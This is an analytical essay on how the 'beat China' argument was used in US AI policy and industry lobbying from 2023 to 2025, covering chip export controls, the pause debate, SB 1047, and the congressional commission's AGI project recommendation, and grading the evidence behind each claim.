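# The appeal to beating China in United States AI policy and industry lobbying, 2023 to 2025

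## The argument and the bodies it is addressed to

The beat-China argument is that the United States should adopt or reject a policy because China would otherwise lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2023 and 2025, American AI companies, a congressional commission and the White House used it to support very different policies, including a crash programme to build human-level AI, limits on chip sales, the right to train models on copyrighted work and an end to state AI laws. The argument is older. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that if the country restricted work on things like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

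OpenAI's letter to the White House of 13 March 2025 is typical. The company, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" (OpenAI, 2025). Its first proposal, a few pages later, was relief from the 781 AI bills already introduced in American states that year. It wanted preemption, in which a federal law or order displaces state laws on the same subject, and gave California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable models, as an example of what to override. On the first page OpenAI footnoted the ages of ChatGPT's users and the worries of American parents, but it gave no source for the 2030 claim.

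### Who receives the argument

OpenAI was responding to a public request for ideas from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. OSTP made the request on 6 February 2025 through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Anyone could reply by 15 March, in at most 15 pages, on any subject from data centres to intellectual property, and officials could reuse the text "without attribution". The replies were input for the AI Action Plan, which President Trump had ordered in January and the White House published on 23 July 2025.

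OSTP's request for comments on the Artificial Intelligence Action Plan does not mention China. It asked for ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". The White House promised in *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) to make the country the "undeniable leader". But when the law and policy forum Just Security reviewed a selection of the replies, it found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them.

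In October 2000, Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission ("the commission") to report to it every year on what trade with China means for national security. According to the commission's *Fact Sheet*, the two party leaders in each chamber choose three members each, for a total of twelve, who serve two-year terms. The commission can recommend laws but cannot make them. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, the first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The commission's definition of AGI combines two different standards, because it describes systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

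A third audience is the officials who run export controls, the American rules that restrict the sale abroad of advanced chips, chip-making tools and, at times, trained models. The rules are meant to limit access to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Washington has tightened the rules on chips for China several times since 2022, but in December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip, as The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* reported. The direction of policy is still unsettled. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between trading the controls away in deals with Beijing and enforcing them strictly.

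Supporters and opponents of chip export controls both use the beat-China argument. According to Just Security's review, the AI company Anthropic urged OSTP to stop the smuggling of chips to China, while the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the controls hurt American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress". Both want the United States to be ahead, but they disagree about the effect of the controls.

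### Four premises

That disagreement is easier to place once the argument is in pieces. It has four premises:

1. **Capability claim.** Chinese AI is close behind American AI, or catching up.
2. **Intent claim.** The Chinese state, or Chinese companies, aim to take the lead.
3. **Cost claim.** The policy in question would change which country leads.
4. **Stakes claim.** The country that comes second will suffer serious and lasting harm.

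The conclusion is that the United States should reject the policy or, where the policy would help it stay ahead, adopt it.

OpenAI makes all four claims in its letter. It writes that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States, that state laws may weaken American competitiveness, and that losing would mean a world run on "autocratic, authoritarian AI". Claims about the stakes tend to be the grandest of the four. The commission wrote in its 2025 report that whoever leads in quantum computing and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

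The conclusion depends on every premise. If Chinese AI is many years behind, the United States can adopt a burdensome law and stay ahead. If the law would not change who leads, even rapid Chinese progress is no reason to reject it. If second place is uncomfortable but bearable, a law that prevents serious accidents at home may be worth the risk of falling behind. The argument also needs the claim about intent, although that premise looks the easiest to drop because a country can end up ahead without trying. A measurement of today's gap doesn't show whether Chinese leaders and companies will keep spending to close it, whether they are competing for the same thing as the Americans, or what they would do with a lead. The argument's advocates usually answer those questions with a claim about intent.

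Even with all four in place, the strength of the argument against a policy is roughly the increase in the chance that China leads, multiplied by the harm if it does. This has to be weighed against whatever good the policy would do.

Suppose that Chinese developers are six months behind and want to lead, and that a state now requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious accidents. The capability claim and the intent claim are not enough to show whether the law changes the outcome, because that also depends on how much it slows American developers. If compliance slows them by 2 per cent, they lose about one week a year, and a lead of 26 weeks lasts 25 years if the two countries otherwise move at the same pace. If the law halved their speed, the same lead would be gone in one year.

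The example supports OpenAI's argument more strongly if Chinese developers are already gaining ten weeks a year. They would then catch up in about 31 months without the mild law and about 28 months with it. Those three months could matter a great deal if something decisive happened in that time, but hardly at all otherwise. However, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To the extent that this is right, slowing American developers also slows Chinese ones, and the American lead shrinks by less than these figures imply.

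A claim about a rule's burden therefore needs its own argument about which companies the rule slows and by how much. OpenAI began to make one when it wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also complained of a "patchwork" of state laws. This seems to me the better reply to the objection that each law is too small to matter, because fifty mild laws that conflict could be far more burdensome than any one of them. Supporting that reply would take an estimate of what the bills likely to pass would require, which a count of 781 proposals does not provide.

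### Grades of support

Each premise can rest on strong evidence or on none, and its support falls into one of four grades: *measured* (a test or statistic), *documented* (a cited official text), *inferred* (a deduction from general facts about China) or *asserted* (no support given). Grading a sentence involves separating its claims, identifying the support the writer offers for each, and checking that the support fits. For example, OpenAI made two claims when it wrote that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 shows the American lead to be small and narrowing. A single model can provide evidence about the size of the lead, but showing that the lead is narrowing requires measurements from at least two dates.

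*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that in January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. But the paper also reports that the best American models stayed a step ahead on key tests, and the commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) warns that such tests often overstate what a model can do.

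To document China's intent, Luong cites the "AI+ Initiative" of August 2025, in which China's State Council set targets for the use of AI in industry, science and public services. The initiative is good evidence of Chinese officials' stated commitments, but weaker evidence that they will meet them.

In its case on copyright, OpenAI wrote that, given the Chinese state's support for critical industries, "there's little doubt" that Chinese developers will have unfettered access to copyrighted data. This may well be true, but OpenAI inferred it from the general character of the Chinese state and cited no Chinese rule, ruling or dataset.

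The 2030 sentence is graded as asserted, which means that OpenAI left it unproven, though somebody else may hold the proof. OpenAI could have cited something. Nearly every congressional briefing on Chinese AI mentions Beijing's goal of being a world leader in the field by 2030, according to Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), though "a world leader" may not mean the same as "overtake us." Some of the proof may be secret, since the commission receives classified briefings and the House committee's report has a classified annex. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill from August, would make official assessment more regular by requiring a report to Congress on China's advanced AI capabilities within 180 days of the bill becoming law and then every year for three years.

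### What counts as a race

The argument turns on which country leads, and people who speak of an AI race mean several things by leading.

People who talk about beating China often mean having the best frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and American companies have the advantage in the computing power behind them. Luong estimates from public figures for 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations and training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25, a ratio of about 33 to 1.

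Others take beating China to mean having the most widely used AI. This contest depends largely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and most leading Chinese developers publish theirs. By March 2026, when Luong wrote, outside developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. The House Homeland Security Committee had this contest in mind when it warned that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy.

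A third meaning is being first to AGI. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, argued in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". Luong explains that the Chinese term English speakers often translate as "artificial general intelligence" refers in Chinese documents to broadly capable AI for goals such as factory productivity, and does not imply equaling human intelligence. A Chinese plan for "general AI" is therefore poor evidence that China is racing to build AGI.

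The fourth item on the list is military advantage, which depends on how quickly armed forces put AI to use. In its full title, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* identifies the fastest military as the likely winner. The list could be longer. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five races, including one to bring AI into the economy and a "race to the bottom".

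Which country is ahead depends on what "ahead" means. The United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI counted, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which puts planned spending by four large American technology companies at $650 billion for 2026. Chinese policymakers and most of the Chinese industry care more about efficient models and their adoption.

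The stakes depend on it too. The White House's Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race, but contributors to Lawfare object that the space race had an endpoint, a flag on the Moon, and AI has none. Without a finish line, a country that is second this year can be first the next. AGI would be a finish line if whoever reached it first won a permanent strategic advantage, a belief Graylin identifies in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The best reason to believe this is that AI may become able to improve itself, so that a small lead would compound. Rhodium Group places this prospect at the center of the current debate over export controls. It doesn't support claims about the stakes that rest on downloads or market share, because customers can switch suppliers.

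OpenAI used several of these meanings in one letter. It wrote of "winning diffusion" in its proposals on export controls, then of America's lead on frontier AI, and then warned that without access to copyrighted data "the race for AI is effectively over". Each use is reasonable in its context, but evidence about one race may not support a premise about another. Qwen's popularity, for example, is evidence about which models people use, while a law like SB 1047 would have applied to the training of frontier models. Someone who cites Qwen's popularity to oppose such a law still has to show how slower training in California would lead a company elsewhere to choose a Chinese model. Policies meant to hold China back can also affect one race and have little effect on another. Luong argues that export controls restrict the chips for training frontier models but do little about the data that Chinese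 factories generate as they use cheaper models.

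## Chip controls, the pause debate and the first state bills, 2023 to mid-2024

The United States imposed its strictest measure against Chinese AI before most of the public argument for it took place. On 7 October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines. It tightened the rules a year later. Its published reasons had little to do with a race to human-level AI.

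### The Commerce Department's reasons

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China used such chips to produce advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses, which the controls were meant to prevent. The bureau published the rule six days later, with much the same list (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). In the announcement, one official, Thea Rozman Kendler, mentioned China's wish to become "a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030", but immediately turned to the surveillance of Chinese citizens and the modernization of the army. The announcement does not mention AGI.

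Officials also had a broader aim. At a public briefing on 13 October they said the new approach was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). They took the phrase from a September speech by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan. Controls meant to keep chips out of weapons can succeed even while Chinese companies build excellent chatbots, but controls meant to preserve a lead succeed only if they slow Chinese developers more than they hurt American ones.

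Transformer reports a third motive, saying that worry about AGI partly drove the Biden administration's chip policy. It traces the work on the controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. That may be right about what some officials privately thought. (Transformer also says that the 2022 controls covered model weights, which they did not.)

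The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), put more emphasis on AI models. It argued that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance tools, and that China wanted such models "to further its goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States". The first claim is an inference from what AI can do. The second is about China's intent, and the rule's introduction cites no Chinese document to support it.

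The 2023 rule also closed a loophole in the 2022 version, which required a license only for chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia had soon designed versions for China with slower connections. The new rule dropped the connection test and extended the license requirement to many more countries. Officials would also now deny licenses by default for sales to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere.

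Opponents of the controls were already citing Chinese competition in their own arguments. A member of Congress forwarded a constituent's warning that the 2022 rule would damage American industry and leave a gap for foreign products, "including those made in China". The Bureau replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and meant to keep the controls narrow. Neither side estimated how large the gap would be or how quickly Chinese chipmakers could fill it.

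### The call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Within weeks Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed a pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. He asserted this without estimating how far behind China was or how much a pause would help it. Schmidt also thought people might be understating the dangers of AI, and he feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies released systems they did not understand. But he wanted the industry to write its own guardrails first, since he thought few people in government knew the subject.

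The letter's organizers had expected the objection. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, a claim also made without evidence. It added that nobody "wins" by building powerful systems that may be uncontrollable. This second reply addresses the stakes claim, because leading is worth much less if the first country to build such a system is also the first harmed by it.

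On 19 April, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Senator Mike Rounds said that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us". He asked three witnesses whether China would ever stop too. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, asked what a pause would change after "five months and 29 days", apart from giving the adversary an advantage. Josh Lospinoso of the defense company Shift5 said adversaries would carry on, but neither he nor Sankar offered a measurement of Chinese progress.

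Matheny, by then president of the research organization RAND, gave the most careful answer. He thought it "close to impossible" to broker a verifiable international pause, and he doubted that democracies would know how to use the time. This is an inference, but it has a real basis, because a government cannot easily see what runs inside another country's data centers. He also supported one claim about China's intentions by citing its national AI strategy, which set the goal of becoming the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030.

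Yet Matheny also gave the senators a reason for a pause that was based on the threat from China. His main worry was AI that could help design cyber and biological weapons, and he thought such a system would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He said the "strongest argument for a pause" was that American labs needed time to fix their cybersecurity. He also wanted a licensing regime for large models. For a senator who accepted his account, the danger from China was a reason to regulate American developers, because rushing to beat China could help it obtain such weapons.

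### Developers and investors in Congress

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the argument more gently than the company did two years later. He told a Senate subcommittee that he supported licensing for the most capable models. He also said that regulation might slow American industry while "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and called it "a peril". It is hard to dispute that this could happen, but he left open whether licensing would slow anyone enough to matter. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval of models in advance would be "disastrous", Tech Brew (2025) reported.

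Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, made the most specific claims. His company prepared training data and had Pentagon contracts. On 18 July 2023 he told a House subcommittee that China was on track that year "to spend roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI", that it had launched over 79 large language models since 2020, and that AI was "China's Apollo Project". The claims appear in *Man and Machine* (2024), the House Armed Services Committee's published record of the hearing.

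When a congressman asked about private investment, Wang agreed that the American total was "an incredible sum" and said that the threefold spending gap he had claimed concerned military uses. His earlier essay, *The AI War and How to Win It*, which the subcommittee also entered in its record, puts the Chinese military's spending on AI in 2020 at between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion and the Pentagon's at between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion, a ratio of about two to one. To get three to one, he would have had to compare the top of the Chinese range with a figure near the bottom of the American one.

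Even a ratio of two to one is uncertain. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated from 2020 purchasing records that the Chinese military probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but warned that it could only estimate a floor. *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat*, an article about the study in The Record, reported that the American and Chinese militaries seemed to spend about the same amount. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request had grown to $1.8 billion for 2024. For Wang's ratio to hold against that figure, China would have needed to spend about $5.4 billion. It may have done so, since much Chinese military spending is secret, but Wang did not show that it had.

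His comparison of spending as a share of each country's military budget was more defensible. By the figures in his essay, China's share was between five and fifteen times that of the United States. The difference is some evidence of priorities, and so of intent, but weaker evidence of capability, because the American military budget was nearly four times as large.

The count of 79 language models is also weak evidence because it does not show how good any of them is. Wang told the same hearing, which was about the Chinese threat, that the United States had "clearly raced ahead" in language models, and he expected Chinese censors to hold the technology back. Another of the three witnesses, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, agreed that language models might be moving the competition "back to the American advantage". Both worried instead that the Pentagon would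 be slow to use the technology.

The record of that hearing also includes "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to Transformer, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". His evidence was mainly about the intent of the Chinese Communist Party, which he said sees AI as a means of controlling the population and wants to spread that model abroad. China's surveillance of its own citizens is well documented. But Andreessen was arguing against safety rules in the United States, so he also needed to show that such rules would help China dominate the world, and this evidence does not show that.

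### "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess"

The fullest reply appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023, between Altman's testimony and Wang's. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) accepted that it would be bad for the United States to cripple its AI industry while China's flourished, but denied that this was about to happen. Helen Toner worked at CSET and sat on the board of OpenAI. The article's first paragraph quotes a warning about China from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

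Their main capability claim was that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. For this they relied on Chinese researchers they had spoken with. That is better than a guess, since those researchers had little reason to belittle their own field to foreigners, but it is not a measurement. Toner, Xiao and Ding supported it with cases where the publicity had run ahead of the product:

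- **WuDao 2.0**, released by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3. Forbes was thrilled. But WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count, and the way its makers posed the test questions flattered it further.
- **Ernie Bot**, the search company Baidu's answer to ChatGPT, made its debut in prerecorded clips. Early users found that it stumbled on basic math and translation.

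They also argued that much of Chinese developers' work consisted of reproducing and adjusting published foreign research, so if the leading developers slowed down, Chinese developers probably would too. That argument weakens the cost claim, as does the House committee's later conclusion about capabilities extracted from American models.

Toner, Xiao and Ding found that, among the Chinese language models they studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese-made ones. One of those three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have been trained with much less computing power than good practice called for. The count is quantitative evidence that Chinese developers depended on American suppliers. It is weaker evidence of how much the chip controls would restrict them, because Chinese groups could still legally rent advanced chips from American cloud companies.

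Censorship was the most distinctive part of the case. Developers everywhere have only crude ways of controlling what a language model writes, so a company that must avoid many topics makes a less useful product. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Rules in force since January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their tools. Draft rules from April would have made developers verify the truth of their training data, which is nearly impossible for text collected from the whole web.

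Sankar had told the Senate about the same Chinese insistence on socialist content, but saw it as a reason to fear a world that used Chinese AI. Both points can be true, since a rule may slow a developer and also make its product worse for its users. But they affect the argument for beating China in opposite ways, because heavier censorship of Chinese models makes a Chinese win more harmful but also less likely.

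Part of the article's argument about regulation weakened within weeks. In July 2023, Chinese regulators issued the final version of the April draft, which required effective efforts to make training data more truthful rather than truthful data, and exempted systems not offered to the public. The article's larger claim, that China trailed by "years, not months", is now out of date, as the tie between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 in January 2026 shows. Toner, Xiao and Ding had allowed that Chinese AI might "yet turn a corner". But China's progress is poor evidence for their opponents' claim that regulation would erode the US lead, because Congress had passed no licensing law in the meantime that could have caused it.

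For 2023, their estimate was probably closer to the truth than the alarming ones. Wang wrote in his essay that China was "at most 1 year behind" in language models. His evidence was GLM-130B, a Chinese model from August 2022 that outperformed GPT-3. But OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, so this result is consistent with a lag of nearly two years, and OpenAI was about to release a much better model. Wang had stronger support for his claim about computer vision, where Chinese companies and universities held the top five places on a standard image-recognition test.

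A six-month pause would not have put China ahead under either estimate of the American lead. Had every American lab stopped while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a lead of two to three years would have shrunk to between 18 and 30 months, and a lead of one year to six months. Schmidt was right that a shorter lead would have benefited China somewhat. A stronger objection would have been that the pause might not end on time, since the Future of Life Institute conceded that the safeguards it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

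### Two essays of 2024

By the summer of 2024, the argument had a specific goal, which was to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before China. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a long series of essays called "Situational Awareness". "Situational Awareness" treats AGI by 2027 as plausible and superintelligence as likely to follow soon after. Aschenbrenner argued that whoever had superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, and so "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

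His claims about China's capabilities concerned what it could do later. He accepted that American labs were ahead, but argued that their security was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms and trained models, then win by outbuilding the United States. Chinese factories could already make reasonably advanced chips, and he noted that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. The electricity figure is measured, and it matters if power becomes the limit on training. The theft is inferred from weak defenses and China's record of industrial espionage, which make it plausible but don't show that it had happened.

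Aschenbrenner's claim about China's intent was a forecast that the Chinese Communist Party would "[wake] up to AGI". This implies that it was not yet racing toward AGI in June 2024. The case for an American sprint therefore depended on what Beijing would do once it noticed AGI, and the sprint itself might make it notice. Aschenbrenner would answer that such a powerful technology cannot go unnoticed for long, which is reasonable if his timeline is right but much less so if AGI is decades away.

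He wanted the labs to accept military-grade security and did not use China as a reason to leave them alone. He expected the government to take over the work eventually, an idea close to what the commission recommended that November. He also called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power. Shortly afterward he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers and now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. The fund gives him a financial interest in being believed, though that is not evidence against the electricity statistics.

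On 25 July, Altman published an opinion article in the Washington Post titled "Who will control the future of AI?". He described a choice between a democratic AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". He wrote that America led in AI but that its lead was "far from guaranteed", and he cited no test or Chinese model to support this. He was more specific about China's intent, citing its stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. That aim is documented, but China's 2017 plan does not define AI leadership as control over other countries, and Altman's contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI relied on some such meaning.

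Altman mostly asked for help. He wanted stronger security at AI companies, public support for data centers and power plants, clearer rules on exports and investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He used China as a reason for the government to spend and coordinate. According to the New Yorker, he had made a similar appeal in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. Transformer recounts that one official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

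### The campaign against SB 1047

State legislators introduced their own AI bills without waiting for Congress. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue a company whose failure to take reasonable care led to a disaster.

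Most objections to the bill had nothing to do with China. Opponents said that it would punish developers for what others did with their models and that the federal government should make such rules. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to write to their representatives because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The quoted line implies that the bill would slow American AI development, but it gives no estimate of the delay and doesn't mention the size of the American lead or China's intentions. Transformer quotes no evidence for this, so the claim appears to have been asserted without support.

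A better argument against the bill concerned open-weight models, which Meta and others release and cannot easily stop strangers from modifying. If liability for what others did with its models had led Meta to stop releasing them, programmers around the world who wanted a free model might have turned to a Chinese one. The United States would then have lost ground in the contest over whose models are used, a possibility that seems more plausible now that Qwen has become popular than it did in 2024. Opponents would still have had to show that the bill put open release at serious risk. Wiener amended it so that the duty to shut down applied only to models still under the developer's control, and to exempt developers whose models others had heavily retrained.

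The bill also applied more widely than the slogan implied, covering companies that did business in California wherever they had their headquarters. A Chinese developer would have faced the same duties if it sold a large enough model there, but not if it stayed out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost without regard to how people used them.

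### What companies spent on lobbying

Spending on lobbying rose sharply over the same two years. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024 in its federal disclosures. Anthropic's reported spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which had lobbied in Washington for years, went from about $19 million to about $24 million. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles the filings, counted 458 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024.

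These figures show that AI companies wanted more from the federal government and were willing to pay for access. They don't show how often anyone mentioned China, because a company must disclose the bills and subjects it lobbied on and the bodies it contacted, but not what it argued or which side it took. Companies also don't divide their spending by subject, so Meta's millions include lobbying on children's online safety and many other issues besides AI.

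The filings also omit most of the activity described above. Congressional testimony, Altman's newspaper article and Aschenbrenner's essays do not count as lobbying under the federal law, and companies report lobbying on California bills such as SB 1047 to the state. A rise in spending also does not show which policies companies used the argument about beating China to support, since both sides of the dispute over chip controls used it.

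## The congressional commission's call for an AGI project, November 2024

Five months after Aschenbrenner forecast a government project to build superintelligence, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a similar project in its annual report of 19 November 2024. The report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* recommends first that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

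### What the project would involve

The commission named two actions. The first was for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and funding, for contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, so a company that builds a large data center for the government may lose its customer before it has recovered the cost of building it. A multiyear contract removes much of that risk.

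The second was for the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels the government can assign to industrial orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, and the Pentagon reserves the rating for a handful of programs. If chips, transformers and cooling equipment had the rating, an AI company working on the project could get them before car makers, hospitals and most military buyers.

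The name overstates what these two measures would do. The army ran the Manhattan Project secretly in government-owned factories, whereas the commission wanted to pay private companies openly. The commission set no budget or deadline, and Tong's Reuters story, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that it offered no specific investment strategies.

The recommendation also includes no measures to stop China from stealing what the project builds. Matheny and Aschenbrenner had both argued that China could get dangerous AI by stealing it from American labs, and a crash program would give China more to steal. The commission's definition of AGI also contains two standards, and a system could meet one and fail the other, so officials who sign a contract to acquire AGI might not be able to tell whether the company has delivered it.

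### The evidence on Chinese capability

One of the commission's key findings was that the United States and China are "neck-and-neck" across all emerging technologies, with each ahead in some. China had a clear advantage in batteries and electric vehicles. In AI, the commission found that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and models. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quoted the "neck-and-neck" line straight after describing the AGI recommendation, so a hurried reader could take it for a verdict on AI, though the article also quoted the commission's qualification that each country leads in some technologies.

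Data was the only area in which it found advantages on both sides. Chinese companies see more of what their users do, and state surveillance supplies them with images of public places, while American companies have better and more varied data.

The commission cited two estimates of how far Chinese models lagged. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the New York Times in February 2024 that the gap was at least a year, and in April Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, put it at two years or more. The chapter also reported that, by June 2024, analysts thought Baidu's Ernie Bot and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 had reached the quality of GPT-4 by some metrics. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the lag on those metrics was about 15 months, which fits fairly well with the two estimates, though those were informed opinions rather than measurements. Test results from January 2025 onwards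 pointed to a shorter lag.

The gap in chipmaking was wider. The commission cited an August 2024 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the computing. It also cited the Economist Intelligence Unit's figure of more than $150 billion in state-led chip investment since 2014. A fund announced in May 2024 would raise the total to $197.5 billion if all of its money was new. This spending is good evidence that the Chinese government wants its own chips, but weaker evidence that it will succeed in getting them. The commission itself thought China "not likely to catch up at scale" on high-end AI chips with current technology.

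The commission treated Huawei's claims cautiously. A Huawei executive had said that the company's Ascend 910B chip reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training large language models, and beat it by 20 percent in some other tests. The commission also cited a CSET analysis, which found that the improvement over Huawei's previous chip was smaller than advertised. Nvidia had launched the A100 in 2020, so even by Huawei's own figures, the 910B trailed a four-year-old chip in training large language models.

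Chinese organizations could, however, rent access to restricted American chips. The voice-recognition company iFlytek, which the US government had blacklisted in 2019, was renting access to A100 chips, and Reuters found in August 2024 that Chinese state-linked bodies were using restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud and others. The commission pointed out that the government's power over cloud services was not as broad as its power over exports. This weakness had a specific remedy that did not require a Manhattan Project.

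For the rest of the comparison the commission relied largely on statistics:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world cloud market, three largest companies, 2024 | 67% | about 8% |
| Share of "elite" AI researchers (top 2%) working there, 2019 | 65% | under 3% |
| The same, 2022 | 57% | 12% |
| Share of "top-tier" AI researchers (top 20%) working there, 2019 | 59% | 11% |
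| The same, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| AI research articles | 359,415 | 575,258 |
| Citations of AI research | 13.3 million | 8.8 million |

The researcher figures are the chapter's best evidence that China was catching up, because they cover two dates. The American lead among top-tier researchers fell from 48 percentage points to 14 in three years. The article counts are much less useful. The commission called publication volume "a flawed metric at best", and American articles received about 37 citations each, compared with about 15 for Chinese ones.

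It also gave reasons to doubt that China's system would turn money and people into better models. Beijing steers capital into AI through "guidance funds", which mix state money with private investment, and researchers at CSET had found that most fell short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. Baidu's chief executive complained in July 2024 that China had too many language models and that they wasted computing power. Censorship also created work for companies, which had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions before releasing a chatbot to test whether its answers were "safe", as well as 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

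The commission recommended a race although its evidence indicated that the United States was ahead. This was consistent, because a country can lose a lead. The commission also had a good example of outsiders underrating a Chinese company. When Washington cut Huawei off from Google's version of Android in 2019, Western critics dismissed the company's replacement, but five years later it was running on over 900 million devices.

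But the recommendation also depends on the claim that this project would keep the United States ahead when its companies' own efforts would not. The commission did not compare the two. Its account of open-weight models suggests one way the project could fail. The New York Times had reported that Chinese developers relied almost entirely on underlying American systems. OpenAI could cut off users in China, as it did in July 2024, but a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. A government program that paid for open-weight models would therefore speed up Chinese developers as well as American ones.

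### What the military evidence supports

The commission's strongest evidence of Chinese intent concerns the army. It cited a CSET study of almost 2,000 contracts that the People's Liberation Army awarded between April and November 2020, 119 of which appeared to relate directly to AI. About 38 percent of the AI contracts were for autonomous vehicles and 17 percent for intelligence and surveillance, but only 4 percent, or five contracts, were for command and control. The commission warned that the sample was small, old and limited to unclassified purchases.

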